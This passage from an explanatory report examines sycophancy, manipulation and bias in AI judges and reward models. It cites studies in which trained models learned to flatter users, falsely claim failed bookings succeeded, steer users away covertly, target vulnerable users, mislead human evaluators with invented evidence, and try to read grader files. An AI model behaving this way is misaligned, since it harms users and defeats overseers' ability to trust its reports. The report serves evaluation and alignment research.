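| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The numbers are differences on a seven-point scale between people who received sycophantic replies and those who received non-sycophantic ones. Whether a reply sounded warm or machine-like made no significant difference to these outcomes, so making a sycophantic reply less friendly probably wouldn't help. Telling people that the reply came from an AI didn't help either.

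Participants nevertheless preferred the sycophantic replies. An earlier version of the paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports that they rated these replies about 9 per cent higher in quality. A judge trained on such ratings would learn to favour the replies that made people less willing to apologise.

Effects over several weeks seem smaller. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, for three weeks. The sycophantic group ended up less satisfied with their real social interactions than the neutral group (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). But they spent no less time with others and were no less humble about their own opinions. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried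 all three kinds of AI without labels, and 54.6 per cent most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

#### Evidence that sycophantic advice can still help

The strongest evidence for tolerating AI judges' errors comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), an experiment with 1,500 participants. It gave people decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then discussed the decision with an AI chatbot, and others decided without one.

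The chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63 per cent more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, rather than pushing them toward extremes. It also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations on tasks with right answers. Of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82.3 per cent had predicted that choices would move apart.

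Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn something useful from a biased adviser and allow for the bias if they expect it. A user who assumes that the assistant calls every plan "lovely" will ignore the word but may still notice advice about a trading licence.

This result doesn't contradict the experiment on personal conflicts, because Conlon and Schwardmann compared a sycophantic AI with no AI, while Cheng and colleagues compared it with an AI that wasn't sycophantic. People could be better off with a sycophantic AI than with none, and better off still with an honest one. A judge chooses between answers that the model could give, so the comparison with an honest answer matters more here. When Conlon and Schwardmann made their chatbot more sycophantic, people's choices converged less, but they still ended up no further apart than without AI.

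They also found that users considered the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and enjoyed it less. Users' approval would then push developers toward flattery only up to a point, but that point may be well past where the chatbot stops being honest. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave one model four sets of instructions and measured how often it was right after a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers. It was right 81.9 per cent of the time when told to be objective, 59.6 per cent with no special instructions, and 8.7 per cent when told to be strongly sycophantic.

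In two studies, people used an objective, ordinary or sycophantic version of a model, 200 of them to discuss policy and 198 to get feedback on emails. They rated the objective version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others, but did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly higher than the ordinary one. A developer who followed these ratings would choose the ordinary version over the objective one, but would have little reason to make it sycophantic. The choice of version also had no significant effect on how often people changed their opinions or how good their final emails were, which supports the view that judges' errors are tolerable in tasks like these.

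#### How much depends on who receives the answer

Unjustified confidence is a more direct danger to someone with a business plan. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people tried to discover a hidden rule from examples. Sycophantic feedback, which gave people examples that fitted their own guesses, made them less likely to find the rule and more confident in those guesses. An ordinary GPT model had much the same effect. *Generative AI Use in Entrepreneurship* (2026), a review, similarly warns that founders' beliefs can shape the questions they ask, and that the answers can then reinforce those beliefs.

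Evidence from politics is less clear. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* draws on three experiments with 3,285 people, but Conlon and Schwardmann point out that standard models had no effect on attitudes in that study. The changes came from models explicitly instructed to be sycophantic or the opposite.

Severe cases are difficult to study with random samples. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined records of conversations that had become delusional. The chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5 per cent of their messages, and one compared an idea to the kind that becomes "multibillion-dollar IP". Such records can't show how much the flattery contributed to the delusions, or how common these conversations are.

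An average effect can hide such cases. Suppose 10,000 people receive reply 5, which calls the sales forecast realistic. Nearly all of them are only daydreaming about a van, but ten buy one and lose £20,000 each. The average loss is only £20 per reply, but Christiano's definition of low stakes limits how much any one decision can matter, and for ten of these users one answer mattered a great deal. The judge scored the answer the same way every time because nothing in the request showed who was about to spend their savings.

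## Where rewarding helpfulness becomes rewarding manipulation

Reply 5 tells the breakfast-van user what they already hoped to hear. A policy can also earn reward by manipulating users, which means changing what they believe, feel or decide in ways that get around their own judgment. A judge of helpfulness can easily reward this, because a manipulated user may go away satisfied.

### What counts as manipulation

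Philosophers disagree about what all manipulation has in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) groups most definitions under three ideas, and each leaves out cases that many people would call manipulative.

| Account | Manipulation is influence that | Fits | Leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | Escapes the person's conscious reasoning | Misdirection, framing effects | Nagging and guilt trips, which people usually notice |
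| Trickery | Leads the person into a faulty belief, emotion or focus of attention | Iago's deception of Othello | Peer pressure |
| Pressure | Makes refusal costly but still possible | Nagging, emotional blackmail | Pure deception |

The trickery account covers more than lying. In the philosopher Robert Noggle's 1996 version, attention is faulty if it dwells on something that matters little to the choice, so a person can manipulate someone with true statements. But appeals to emotion aren't always manipulative. Graphic warnings about smoking may contain no new information, but they don't obviously manipulate anyone.

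Some philosophers count either trickery or pressure as manipulation, and others doubt that any definition will cover every case. They also disagree about whether manipulation requires intent, which matters for AI because nobody knows whether a language model intends anything. Michael Klenk's account avoids this problem by defining manipulation as a kind of negligence, in which the influencer disregards whether the method gives the person reasons. Some training rewards fit this description. If training rewards a model whenever the user decides to buy a van, the model gets the same reward whether it explained the costs or frightened the user into deciding.

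Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe four features that a definition of manipulation by AI could use. A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so would increase its reward in training. It has intent if we can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves an objective. Its influence is covert to the degree that people are unaware of how the system is trying to change them, and harmful if they would have been better off without that influence.

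Each feature is hard to measure, and Carroll and colleagues don't combine them into one definition. They do think covertness is probably necessary for manipulation, because they regard influence that a person knows about as persuasion if the person accepts it and coercion if the person doesn't.

A sycophantic assistant goes along with the user's existing view, while a manipulative one can push against it. An assistant that hides its own mistake by talking someone out of a sound plan is manipulative but not sycophantic. The two overlap when flattery makes a person less likely to check what the assistant says next.

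Honest persuasion can also strongly challenge a user's view. Reply 1 argues against the user's view of the forecast by giving a reason the user can examine. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) similarly distinguishes persuasion, which can work through reasons that people consciously evaluate, from manipulation, which often hides the influencer's intentions or exploits emotional weaknesses.

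### The same sentence in two conversations

Suppose the breakfast-van assistant can also book pitches. Every sentence in this table is true in both conversations.

| Sentence | Helpful when | Manipulative when |
|---|---|---|
| "Two food vans near the station closed last year." | The user asks how risky the site is | The assistant's attempt to book the pitch has failed, and it mentions the closures so that the user will drop the request |
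| "The council allocates the last pitch on Friday." | The user asks how long they have to decide | The user has twice asked for time to think, and the assistant repeats the deadline in every reply |
| "You know catering better than your sister does." | The user, a chef, asks who should plan the menu | The sister, an accountant, has questioned the sales forecast |

The remark about closures resembles an example from Carroll and colleagues, in which someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about real crashes. The remark is covert, and it fits the trickery account because it draws attention away from the failed booking. It could help the user if the site is bad, but that wouldn't make it honest. Most philosophers accept that manipulation can benefit its target.

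The repeated deadline is harder to classify. The assistant hides nothing, so only the account of manipulation as pressure clearly covers it. Under Carroll and colleagues' distinction, it would be coercion, since the user notices the pressure and doesn't accept it. But they also describe coercion as leaving a person only one acceptable choice, and this user can still say no. A developer who looked only for covert influence would miss the nagging.

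The remark about the sister flatters the user, but its main effect is to discredit the one person who has found the flaw in the plan. A judge told to look for praise might notice the flattery but miss this effect.

### What a judge can't see in one answer

A judge that reads only the answer has to score each of these sentences the same way in both conversations, so it will be wrong in one of them. Suppose the remark about closures is honest in 98 conversations out of 100. The judge is most accurate if it always accepts the remark, which makes it right 98 per cent of the time and wrong in the two conversations where the assistant is manipulating the user.

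Reading the whole conversation would reveal the repeated deadline and the sister's doubts. It might not reveal the failed booking, which could appear only in a record of the assistant's actions. It also would not show whether the user later regretted giving up the pitch.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, faced the same limit when they used AI classifiers to study 1.5 million conversations with Claude. They looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs or lead them to make value judgments that weren't really theirs or act against their values. Manipulation is only one possible cause, since users often asked Claude to decide for them.

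Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned to say things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear cases in that sample where a user's value judgments had become distorted. But they could detect one only if the user recognised the harm within the same conversation, and they warn that recognition may take years.

AI judges can detect some manipulation from the text. *But what is your honest answer?* (2025) tested judges on answers from a small model, some written under instructions meant to provoke manipulation. A single judge scored 0.846 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. This means that, given one manipulative and one ordinary answer, it would pick out the manipulative one about 85 per cent of the time.

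A judge that flags manipulative answers is less useful when manipulation is rare. Suppose it catches 80 per cent of manipulative answers and wrongly flags 20 per cent of the others. If 100 answers in 100,000 are manipulative, the judge flags 80 of them along with 19,980 harmless ones. Only about one flag in 250 is correct, so penalising every flagged answer would mostly train the policy to avoid whatever the judge tends to flag.

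Longer tests provide more context, but a judge still has to interpret it. *CogManip* (2026) tested 13 models for 15 manipulation strategies in 1,000 simulated conversations. It used an AI judge and acknowledges that assessing covert manipulation involves subjective interpretation.

### Satisfying a rater and changing one

A policy can satisfy a rater by giving answers that meet the rater's standards, or by changing those standards so that the rater approves of answers they would once have rejected.

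Suppose a user rates three replies in a conversation. An honest policy earns 0.8 for each reply. Another policy starts by suggesting that anyone who criticises the van is jealous. The user finds this slightly odd and gives it 0.5, but then starts to distrust criticism and gives full marks to the two flattering replies that follow.

| Policy and standards | First reply | Second reply | Third reply | Total |
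|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.4 |
| Manipulative, by the user's standards at the time | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| Manipulative, by the user's original standards | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Honesty scores higher than manipulation (0.8 versus 0.5) when training counts only the next rating, but manipulation scores higher (2.5 versus 2.4) when training counts the whole conversation.

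*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) adds a variable, θ, to the usual reward function to represent a person's current standards. The same action can then earn one reward under θ and another under θ′, the person's standards after they have changed. Existing training methods may reward the system for moving people from θ to θ′.

Always judging the assistant by the user's original standards would remove that incentive, but it would also penalise good teaching. A user who learns how to check a sales forecast may come to prefer blunter comments, and the assistant shouldn't be scored lower for that. The paper compares eight possible objectives and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

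An AI judge with fixed weights has an advantage over human users here, because reading a flattering answer doesn't change how it scores criticism later. The policy can exploit the judge's existing faults but can't give it lasting new ones. The advantage disappears if the judge's task is to predict the user's rating, or if the developer keeps retraining it on users' votes, because users' changed standards then affect the reward.

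### Two experiments from 2024

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to influence the users who rated it. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Other language models played the users, who discussed personal problems, asked for help with bookings, sought advice about risky choices or raised political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the model had learned to encourage harmful plans, claim that failed bookings had succeeded and agree with extreme opinions.

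In one version, only 2 per cent of the simulated users would reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from hints about their character and gave them that encouragement, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

The researchers also used an AI judge to remove harmful conversations from the training data. That helped in some settings, but it did not remove the incentive behind the booking assistant's deception. The assistant stopped lying about failed bookings and began steering users away from booking at all, which was harder to detect.

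The model's written reasoning was also a poor guide to its intent, because it almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user's well-being.

These results depend on the simulated users, some of which the researchers had designed to reward bad advice. Williams and colleagues also point out that paid raters are harder to exploit individually, because the policy usually has no information about who will rate its answer. The same is true of an AI judge separate from the user. But a policy can still exploit weaknesses that most raters share.

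Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found this with human evaluators. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. The first model's rewards came from models of human judgment, and the second earned its rewards by passing two simple tests similar to the checks people made. The evaluators then had three minutes to judge an answer or ten minutes to judge a program.

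| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Evaluators' error rate before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Questions, judgments of similar answers | 6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Training barely made the models more accurate, but people approved of their answers more often. For questions with the task-specific reward, evaluators accepted 65.1 per cent of wrong answers after training, up from 41.0 per cent before. The model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. This fits the trickery account, although nobody had asked the model to mislead anyone. A detection method that had worked almost perfectly on a deliberately sabotaged model did no better than chance on this one.

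The time limits probably made people easier to mislead, and both studies used older models. Later evidence from commercial products, including the GPT-4o update of April 2025, supports part of the concern.

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 real conversations that users had rated. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average when users had acted against their own values, and those conversations often contained signs of regret. A developer who relied on the ratings would therefore miss much of the harm that users didn't notice.

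The preference model they tested did better than those ratings might suggest. Using it to choose among up to 32 replies to each of 360 prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers didn't reduce the share of such answers or raise it much. So training with this model wouldn't remove disempowering answers, though it might not cause them.

### Rewarding persuasion

A developer can also reward persuasion directly. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments in which 76,977 people in Britain discussed political issues with AI models. In one experiment, a reward model scored at least 12 candidate replies by how much it predicted each would change the person's opinion, and the system sent the one with the highest score.

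For two open models, this increased persuasion by 2.32 percentage points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.22 points. Training the same models to imitate persuasive conversations instead raised accuracy by 4.89 points and didn't significantly increase persuasion.

The false claims seem to have been a by-product of persuasion rather than its cause. Telling a model to invent information made it less accurate but no more persuasive. Replies persuaded people mainly by including many factual claims, and models that made more claims tended to get more of them wrong. When told to focus on information, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and only 62 per cent of them were accurate. That is at least nine inaccurate claims, more than most people would check.

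This kind of influence looks like honest persuasion because it consists of evidence, and it resembles what many rubrics reward. If a judge gives marks for specific facts without checking them, training could make answers more persuasive and less accurate, even though nobody meant to reward persuasion.

Other incentives produce a similar trade-off. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained models to win over simulated audiences. Sales rose by 6.3 per cent and deceptive marketing by 14.0 per cent. In simulated elections, a 4.9 per cent gain in votes came with 22.3 per cent more disinformation. The models did this even when instructed to remain truthful.

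Persuasiveness is useful when the model is right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to influence people taking a quiz. They became more accurate when Claude argued for the correct answer and less accurate when it argued for a wrong one. A judge that rewards persuasive writing therefore needs some way to tell whether the answer being argued for is correct.

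### What developers say they will limit

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the risks covered by its safety framework. The current version, Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets a threshold for models that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must also be likely to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Reaching the threshold triggers a review of the company's safeguards, though the company calls the threshold exploratory.

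The threshold covers people misusing a model to manipulate others, but not an ordinary assistant that learns from its reward to discourage a booking, because nobody is misusing the assistant and the harm is small.

Google DeepMind's testing methods are more relevant to everyday training. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) describes nine studies with more than 10,000 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Researchers measured people's attitudes before and after a conversation, tested how they then behaved, and counted manipulative tactics in the transcripts. This let them detect changes in people that a judge of a single answer can't.

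Success at manipulating people in one area didn't predict success in another, and the AI was least effective on health. So a developer can't assume that a model that fails to manipulate people about dietary supplements will also fail to manipulate them about investments.

A rule about conduct can cover smaller harms than a capability threshold does. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, written mainly by Askell and Carlsmith, lists honesty among the things the company wants from all its current models. But honesty in each sentence isn't enough to prevent manipulation, as the remark about closures shows, so a judge applying such a rule would still need to see the conversation around the answer.

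### Which verdicts carry the risk

Most verdicts on style have nothing to do with manipulation. If a judge prefers bullet points, long sentences or goblins, the reader may be irritated but can still evaluate the advice. The low rate of severe cases also gives some support for tolerating judges' errors. Sharma and colleagues found severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common severe form of disempowerment potential, in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

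The rate was substantially higher in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health, and about one conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. A judge's preference for a reassuring tone is harmless when the response is a comment on a menu, but it could matter a great deal when someone is deciding whether to see a doctor. Preferences for urgency, confidence or criticism of other people are similarly risky when the user is about to make a decision and can't easily check the answer.

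When verdicts depend on whether the user agrees, buys or returns, training directly rewards the policy for changing the user. A developer can remove that incentive by leaving users' reactions out of the reward and having a separate judge read the whole conversation. The judge would still need a way to check the model's claims. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study weren't the models' users, and the models still learned to mislead them.

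## Whether errors are noticed and repaired in time

Consistent errors don't cancel out, so the case for tolerating them depends heavily on the assumption that they will be noticed and corrected in time. Small errors are the hardest to notice, and training can amplify them.

### How many checks it takes to find a bias

Suppose a developer suspects that a judge favours comments opening with "Picture this". An auditor collects pairs of comments, one with the phrase and one without, and confirms that the two are equally good. The judge then picks a winner from each pair. An unbiased judge should pick the phrase about half the time, but chance will make the split uneven. Across n pairs, the standard error, which is the typical size of that chance variation, is 0.5 ÷ √n. By a common rule of thumb, a result is evidence of bias only if it lies at least two standard errors from an even split, so

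pairs needed = 1 ÷ (share of pairs where the judge picks the phrase − 0.5)²

The effect of the same bias on training follows from two formulas given earlier. If the judge is a reward model that picks the phrase 51 per cent of the time, the phrase is worth ln(51 ÷ 49), or 0.04, in reward. Ideal training then gives

odds after training = odds before × (share picking the phrase ÷ share rejecting it)^β

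The table takes β as 20 and assumes that the phrase opens 1 per cent of comments before training.

| Judge picks the phrase | Pairs needed | Time at one minute a pair | Share of comments after one generation | After three generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 1.7 hours | 97% | Over 99% |
| 55% | 400 | 6.7 hours | 36% | Over 99% |
| 52% | 2,500 | 42 hours | 5% | 55% |
| 51% | 10,000 | 167 hours | 2% | 10% |

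An audit with only these minimum numbers of pairs would miss the bias about half the time. Catching it four times in five would take about twice as many pairs. An audit of 100 pairs would flag the 51 per cent judge about one time in twenty, hardly more often than it would flag an unbiased one. Yet three generations of training with the 51 per cent judge would make the phrase ten times as common.

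Counting the phrase in the policy's answers takes much less work. In 100,000 comments, a rise from 1 to 2 per cent means about 1,000 more uses of "Picture this", and chance would normally account for only a few dozen. A program can count them in seconds, but someone first has to suspect the phrase, as a researcher at OpenAI did with "goblin".

### Looking for faults nobody has named

A developer could test a judge for bias on every feature it can think of, but some of the results would be false alarms due to chance. Under the two-standard-error rule, an unbiased judge tested on the 87 attributes that Cao and colleagues studied would appear biased on about four.

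Automated searches can suggest where to look for biases. *UNMASK* (2026) describes a program that searched the preference data in RewardBench 2 and found known biases related to length, formatting and apologetic refusals without instructions to look for them. In the part of the data about following precise instructions, it tested 95 candidate features and found nothing. Either the data contained no such pattern or the program had no way to express it. *RewardExplainer* (2026) identified six suspect preferences in one reward model using only 50 pairs of answers. Retraining on examples aimed at such preferences made three reward models more resistant to superficial cues.

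If comments with headings usually win, the judge may overrate headings, or the people who use them may write better comments. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) proved that the judge's comparisons alone can't distinguish these explanations, because the verdicts depend on the sum of a comment's quality and any bonus for headings. Raising the estimated quality of every comment with headings by 0.1 and lowering the bonus by 0.1 leaves every predicted verdict unchanged. Using 26 times as many comparisons gave the researchers no more information about the split.

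Trusted labels provide the missing information. With ten or more of them, the researchers' test of whether to correct a judge never wrongly approved a correction in 6,000 decisions, although their sample can't rule out an error rate of up to 6 per cent. Researchers can also get this information by writing the same content in two ways and having the judge compare the versions. In such pairs, GPT-4o-mini always preferred the more elaborate version to the simpler one, and markdown to plain text.

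The same study gives some support to the tolerant view. Correcting for elaboration helped five cheap judges identify 20 to 32 percentage points more of the best answers, but it made no difference to the most capable judges, which didn't have this bias. The test used factual answers with a known number of true statements, so it didn't measure whether those judges are equally fair about tone.

### How developers audited training in 2026

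Some developers look for faults during training. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on a model trained in 147 environments, describes audits every one to three days, each covering 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. Programs searched the records for crashes, impossible results and signs of cheating, such as attempts to read the grader's files. The developers also rebuilt the work from the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment and checked what it actually did. They confirmed every finding in the raw logs before acting on it.

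An audit every few days could catch a fault long before any user saw it. But most of the checks in such an audit rely on definite traces, and a comment that praises a weak sales forecast leaves none. Reading the highest-scoring answers is the check most likely to help with style, because if a judge overrates praise, those answers should be full of praise.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide for practitioners, recommends logging every answer during training, because the score rises even when a policy is gaming the reward. Evaluation is often less careful. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most pipelines either treat a judge's verdicts as the truth or apply rough corrections, such as combining the judge's answers to several versions of a prompt.

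Wang and colleagues also tested whether an AI agent could find when in training a policy began to exploit a planted bias. The agent sampled answers from across the training run, picked a suspicious habit, and then narrowed down when it spread. It succeeded in three cases, in most of which the habit was a particular wording or template. The researchers warn that detecting subtler habits may require human auditors or a stronger outside evaluation.

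### Days for flattery, months for goblins

OpenAI recognised the flattery in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o three days after the rollout began and had restored the previous version about two days later. But after first counting the goblin mentions, it took about four months to retire the Nerdy personality, and by then GPT-5.5 was already in training.

OpenAI fixed the flattery, the more harmful fault, faster than the goblins, as the tolerant view would predict. But the flattery was also easier to notice and fix. It became much worse in a single update, so users could compare the new model with the one they had used a week before, and OpenAI had a recent version to restore. The goblins became more frequent over several releases, and going back to a model without them would have meant giving up other improvements.

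Even with sycophancy, the quick repair fixed only the sudden increase. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update, and it described the restored version as more balanced rather than free of sycophancy.

Five days is also long by Christiano's measure of latency, which counts answers. If each of the 500 million weekly users OpenAI reported received only one answer a week, ChatGPT gave more than 350 million answers in those five days, though the update didn't reach everyone at once.

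After the rollback, OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before release and to let behaviour or personality problems block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let some users try new models early. These changes address what went wrong in April, when the company went ahead despite its testers' unease. But a sycophancy test wouldn't detect a rise in mentions of goblins, and GPT-5.1 mentioned them more often when it launched about six months later.

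Testing before release can also come too late for an easy repair, as it did with GPT-5.5's goblins. A company that finds a fault at that stage can hold the model back, but repairing the model may take another round of training, and the company may be reluctant to delay a launch over a harmless metaphor.

### What a rollback can't undo

Restoring an earlier model changes only later answers. Suppose that on the Saturday after the GPT-4o update, the breakfast-van user asked for comments, was told that one in five was realistic, and booked a pitch for a year. By Wednesday the assistant might give better advice, but the user would still owe the rent and might never ask again.

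Text that users have already copied into emails, websites and business plans stays there too. Other companies may later train on some of it.

A developer's own training data can also preserve the fault, which is why OpenAI had to filter its data as well as remove the reward for goblins. A search for "goblin" finds most of the relevant examples, but no keyword search finds every answer that accepts a user's mistaken forecast, so a person or another AI judge would have to read the examples.

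Users' habits may be harder to reverse. OpenAI said that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. Someone who has come to rely on an assistant that always agrees may find the corrected version cold. If such users complain, the developer has a reason to undo the repair.

### What a few trusted labels can do

Since some damage outlasts a repair, it is better to correct the judge's verdicts before training on them. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, used trusted labels for 5 per cent of a dataset to correct errors in the rest. Their method estimates two error rates: μ, the chance that a good answer gets a bad mark, and ν, the chance that a bad answer gets a good one. Among answers with the same error rates,

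true share of good answers = (share marked good − ν) ÷ (1 − μ − ν)

Suppose a judge marks 60 per cent of a set of comments as good, and it mislabels 10 per cent of the good comments and 30 per cent of the bad ones. The true share of good comments is then (0.6 − 0.3) ÷ (1 − 0.1 − 0.3), or 50 per cent. In practice a judge makes more mistakes on some answers than on others, so the method predicts separate error rates for each answer. It adjusts those predictions until the corrected labels resemble the trusted labels on similar answers.

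The researchers then compared reward models by how well their scores matched the true labels. On this measure, 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than giving every answer the average score.

| Dataset | No correction | Best method without trusted labels | CleanRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | −0.187 | 0.286 | 0.343 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.383 | 0.458 | 0.483 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.652 | 0.769 | 0.803 |

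CleanRM did best on all three datasets, but a method without trusted labels achieved most of the improvement. Policies trained on the corrected rewards were also safer. On one safety test, Qwen3-8B scored 0.794 when trained on CleanRM's rewards and 0.665 when trained on uncorrected ones.

Pan and colleagues introduced errors by changing labels in each dataset, and treated the original labels as correct. UltraFeedback's original labels came from GPT-4, so on that dataset CleanRM recovered GPT-4's labels, including any consistent errors in them. The method can bring a reward model closer to a trusted set of labels, but the developer still has to decide whose labels to use.

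Human labels can also correct a judge's assessment of a finished model. The judge scores a large set of answers, and people and the judge both score a small set. Then

estimated quality = judge's average on the large set + average of (human score − judge's score) on the small set

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, calculated how much human labelling can be saved by using a sample of human labels to correct an AI judge's scores. At best, the correction multiplies the effective number of human labels by 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²), where ρ is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. If the judge is right no more often than the model it is evaluating, ρ² is at most 0.5, so the multiplier is at most 2. In that case, 1,000 human labels combined with any number of AI verdicts are no more informative than 2,000 human labels alone.

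The gains were smaller in practice. When GPT-4 judged chat answers, the multiplier was always below 2, and in the earlier studies that Dorner and colleagues reviewed, the gain rarely exceeded 50 per cent. Larger gains are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task. For example, spotting a forbidden opening compliment is far easier than writing a useful comment on a business plan.

The same paper explains why a high rate of agreement with people is poor evidence that a judge is unbiased. A judge that agrees with people 85 per cent of the time could still overrate a model by 15 percentage points if all its mistakes favoured that model. If it also underrated a competitor by 15 points, it could reverse the order of two models almost 30 points apart.

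### Removing a known bias

Once developers know about a bias, they may be able to remove it from a reward model without retraining. In *One Bias After Another*, the researchers collected pairs of answers that differed in one feature, such as short and long versions of the same correct solution. They recorded the reward model's internal activity for each answer and averaged the differences between paired answers, which gave a direction associated with length. They then subtracted that direction from the model's activity before the model calculated a score.

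The edits worked fairly well against biases involving length and expressions of uncertainty, and reduced some biases toward an answer's position in a list. Before the length edit, one reward model preferred correct solutions to incorrect ones 81 per cent of the time when the correct solution was concise, but only 56 per cent when it was wordy. Afterwards, the figures were 82 and 76 per cent. The length edit lowered the five models' average accuracy on a general test only slightly, from 70.1 to 69.3 per cent.

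That reward model was biased against long answers. Its developers had used data chosen to prevent a preference for length, and the researchers think such efforts can overcorrect.

The same reward model's tendency to agree with users was much harder to remove. The table shows how often the model accepted a user's suggestion before and after an edit meant to reduce this tendency. It separates wrong suggestions on questions the model could answer correctly from right suggestions on questions it would otherwise get wrong.

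| Questions | Wrong suggestions accepted | Right suggestions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 75.6% → 88.7% | 96.3% → 27.6% |
| General knowledge | 50.0% → 36.2% | 82.6% → 37.2% |

On mathematics, the edit made the model worse in both respects. On general knowledge, it reduced harmful agreement but reduced helpful agreement even more. Other reward models often accepted fewer wrong suggestions after the edit, usually with a similar loss of helpful agreement. The researchers concluded that these models represent agreement and useful information in much the same way, so subtracting one also removes the other.

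Removing one bias can also strengthen another. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model with a reward that subtracted points for length. Its answers became shorter, as intended, but sounded more confident and were less accurate on open trivia questions. Training without the length penalty caused neither problem. A model trained with the penalty could similarly shorten a comment on a business plan by dropping "I might be wrong about the local footfall", which would make the comment sound more certain.

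An audit on a fixed set of answers can't show whether a repair to the reward has worked. Lamparth and colleagues proved that a successful repair, a repair that shifts the problem to another bias and an overcorrection can all give identical results on such a set, even if the auditor knows the true quality of every answer. Training also moves the policy toward answers that the set may not represent. The auditor has to examine what a policy learns from the repaired reward, or at least which answers the reward selects, and measure several traits at once. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods and found that none had enough reported evidence to establish that it had removed a bias.

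*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) later did some of this testing, with encouraging results. Its method edits several biases from a predefined list and chooses which edits to apply to each new dataset. Two small policies trained with an edited reward model became less wordy and less sycophantic, while the quality of their answers stayed about the same. Claude Sonnet 5 scored all three traits, but not confidence, which had increased in the length-penalty experiment.

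### When to leave a verdict to an AI judge

Four questions help to decide whether a developer can safely delegate a verdict to an AI judge. Can someone see the error in the answer itself? Would a bias be easy to detect? Is the verdict about the text or its effect on a person? Is the judge independent of whatever scores the final result? The table applies these questions to four tasks.

| Task | Error visible in the answer | Bias cheap to detect | Text or person | Independent final score | Decision |
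|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammar | Yes | Yes | Text | Easy to arrange | Delegate |
| Tone of a support reply | Mostly | For named features | Both | Available from customers | Delegate, with regular audits |
| Quality of a story | Partly | No | Mostly text | Requires human readers | Delegate specific faults only |
| Advice to a distressed user | Often not | No | Person | Slow and difficult | Don't delegate |

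Anyone fluent in English can see the error in "the commuters was hungry". A developer can plant such mistakes in good prose and count how many the judge misses. The judge might also mark down phrases that are correct but informal, which the developer can easily check by having it score pairs of sentences that differ in formality but not in meaning.

Many errors in a support reply can be found by comparing it with the customer's request. In one of Pan and colleagues' examples, the request is to move something to 10 am, but the reply changes the time to 2 pm. A developer can test for a bias toward warmth by having the judge score a warm and a brisk version of the same reply. Because training for warmth can make a model less accurate, the reward should also include a separate check of the facts. The final score could depend on whether the customer had to write again, which a friendly tone alone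 wouldn't prevent.

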